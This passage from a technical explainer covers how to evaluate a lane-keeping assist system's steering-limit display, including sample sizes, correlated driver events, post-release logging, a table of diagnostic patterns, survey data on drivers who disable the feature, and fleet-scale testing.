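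Lead time is more sensitive because every driver contributes a value rather than a yes or no. If lead times vary with a standard deviation of one second, 63 drivers per group are enough to detect a difference of half a second. The team can therefore use lead time to evaluate the bar.

Observing no collisions is weak evidence of safety. If none of 79 drivers collides, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent.

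Putting each driver through more tight bends helps less than it appears to, since a careful driver tends to be careful on all of them. With *m* bends per driver and a correlation *r* between one driver's results, the number of events is worth only

events ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Six bends for each of 79 drivers give 474 events. If the correlation *r* between events from the same driver is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 190 independent events. Only the first bend in each set comes as a surprise.

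### What to log after release

Once the cars are on sale, the maker can measure rare events among people who have stopped thinking about the system, which no laboratory can do. For each bend that uses more than about 70 per cent of the limit, the car should store the demand, the limit the software assumed, the command, the applied action and the car's position in its lane. It should also store the times of any alerts, the driver's steering and braking, the motor temperature and the software version.

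The record should also include the quality of the lane markings. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) uses road data from production cars and identifies faded markings, low contrast, sharp curves and combinations of these as the main contributors to failures. Without a record of marking quality, an engineer could mistake a camera's failure to detect the line for a motor reaching its limit.

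The team can use these records to calculate time at the limit per 1,000 km, alerts per 1,000 km, the share of bends on which drivers step in, and near misses, such as a wheel on the line. It should break down the interventions by how much of the limit each bend required. Drivers who understand the car will rarely step in when a bend requires 50 per cent of the limit, and will nearly always do so when it requires more than 100 per cent.

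| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels cross the line while the bar still shows headroom | The assumed limit is wrong | Repeat the steering sweep and move the mark |
| Drivers step in equally often on easy and tight bends | They can't tell where the limit is | Display or training |
| Drivers act later each month on tight bends | Growing over-reliance | Earlier slowing by the car; attention monitoring |
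| Many alerts, no driver action, no drift | Needless alerts or too tight a limit | Threshold or limit |
| Drivers switch the system off soon after alerts | Alert burden | Reduce the number of tight bends the car enters too fast |
| Time at the limit jumps after an update | The policy's own limit has moved | Withdraw the update and measure again |

One confirmed line crossing while the display shows headroom is enough to reopen the design without waiting for statistics, because it means the display is giving drivers false information.

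The records don't cover people who have stopped using the system. *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, by Klingegård and Larsson, reports a 2021 survey of 1,822 drivers. Of the 636 who had lane-keeping assistance, 175 (28 per cent) did not use it, compared with 10 per cent of those with adaptive cruise control. Among those who did use lane keeping, 68 per cent had experienced situations where they had to turn it off when they wanted to use it, most often because of bad weather or glare. Only 26 per cent felt comfortable using it on curvy roads.

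The survey's respondents came through a Facebook advertisement, and 87 per cent of the lane-keeping users in the analysis were men, so the exact shares may not apply to other drivers. The survey's list of reasons for turning the system off omitted bends that were too tight. A maker should count the cars in which the feature stays off and ask their owners why, listing the steering limit as a possible answer. Frequent alerts could be one reason, as they were with the MiniMed 670G insulin pump.

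A large fleet also makes small differences measurable. Suppose 10,000 cars each meet five bends a year that are too tight for them, and the maker gives a new display to a random half of the cars. If wheels cross the line on 1.5 per cent of these bends with the old display and 1 per cent with the new one, the formula above requires about 7,750 bends for each display. The fleet would supply these in about 16 weeks, or longer if a few commuters on the same bend account for most of the events.
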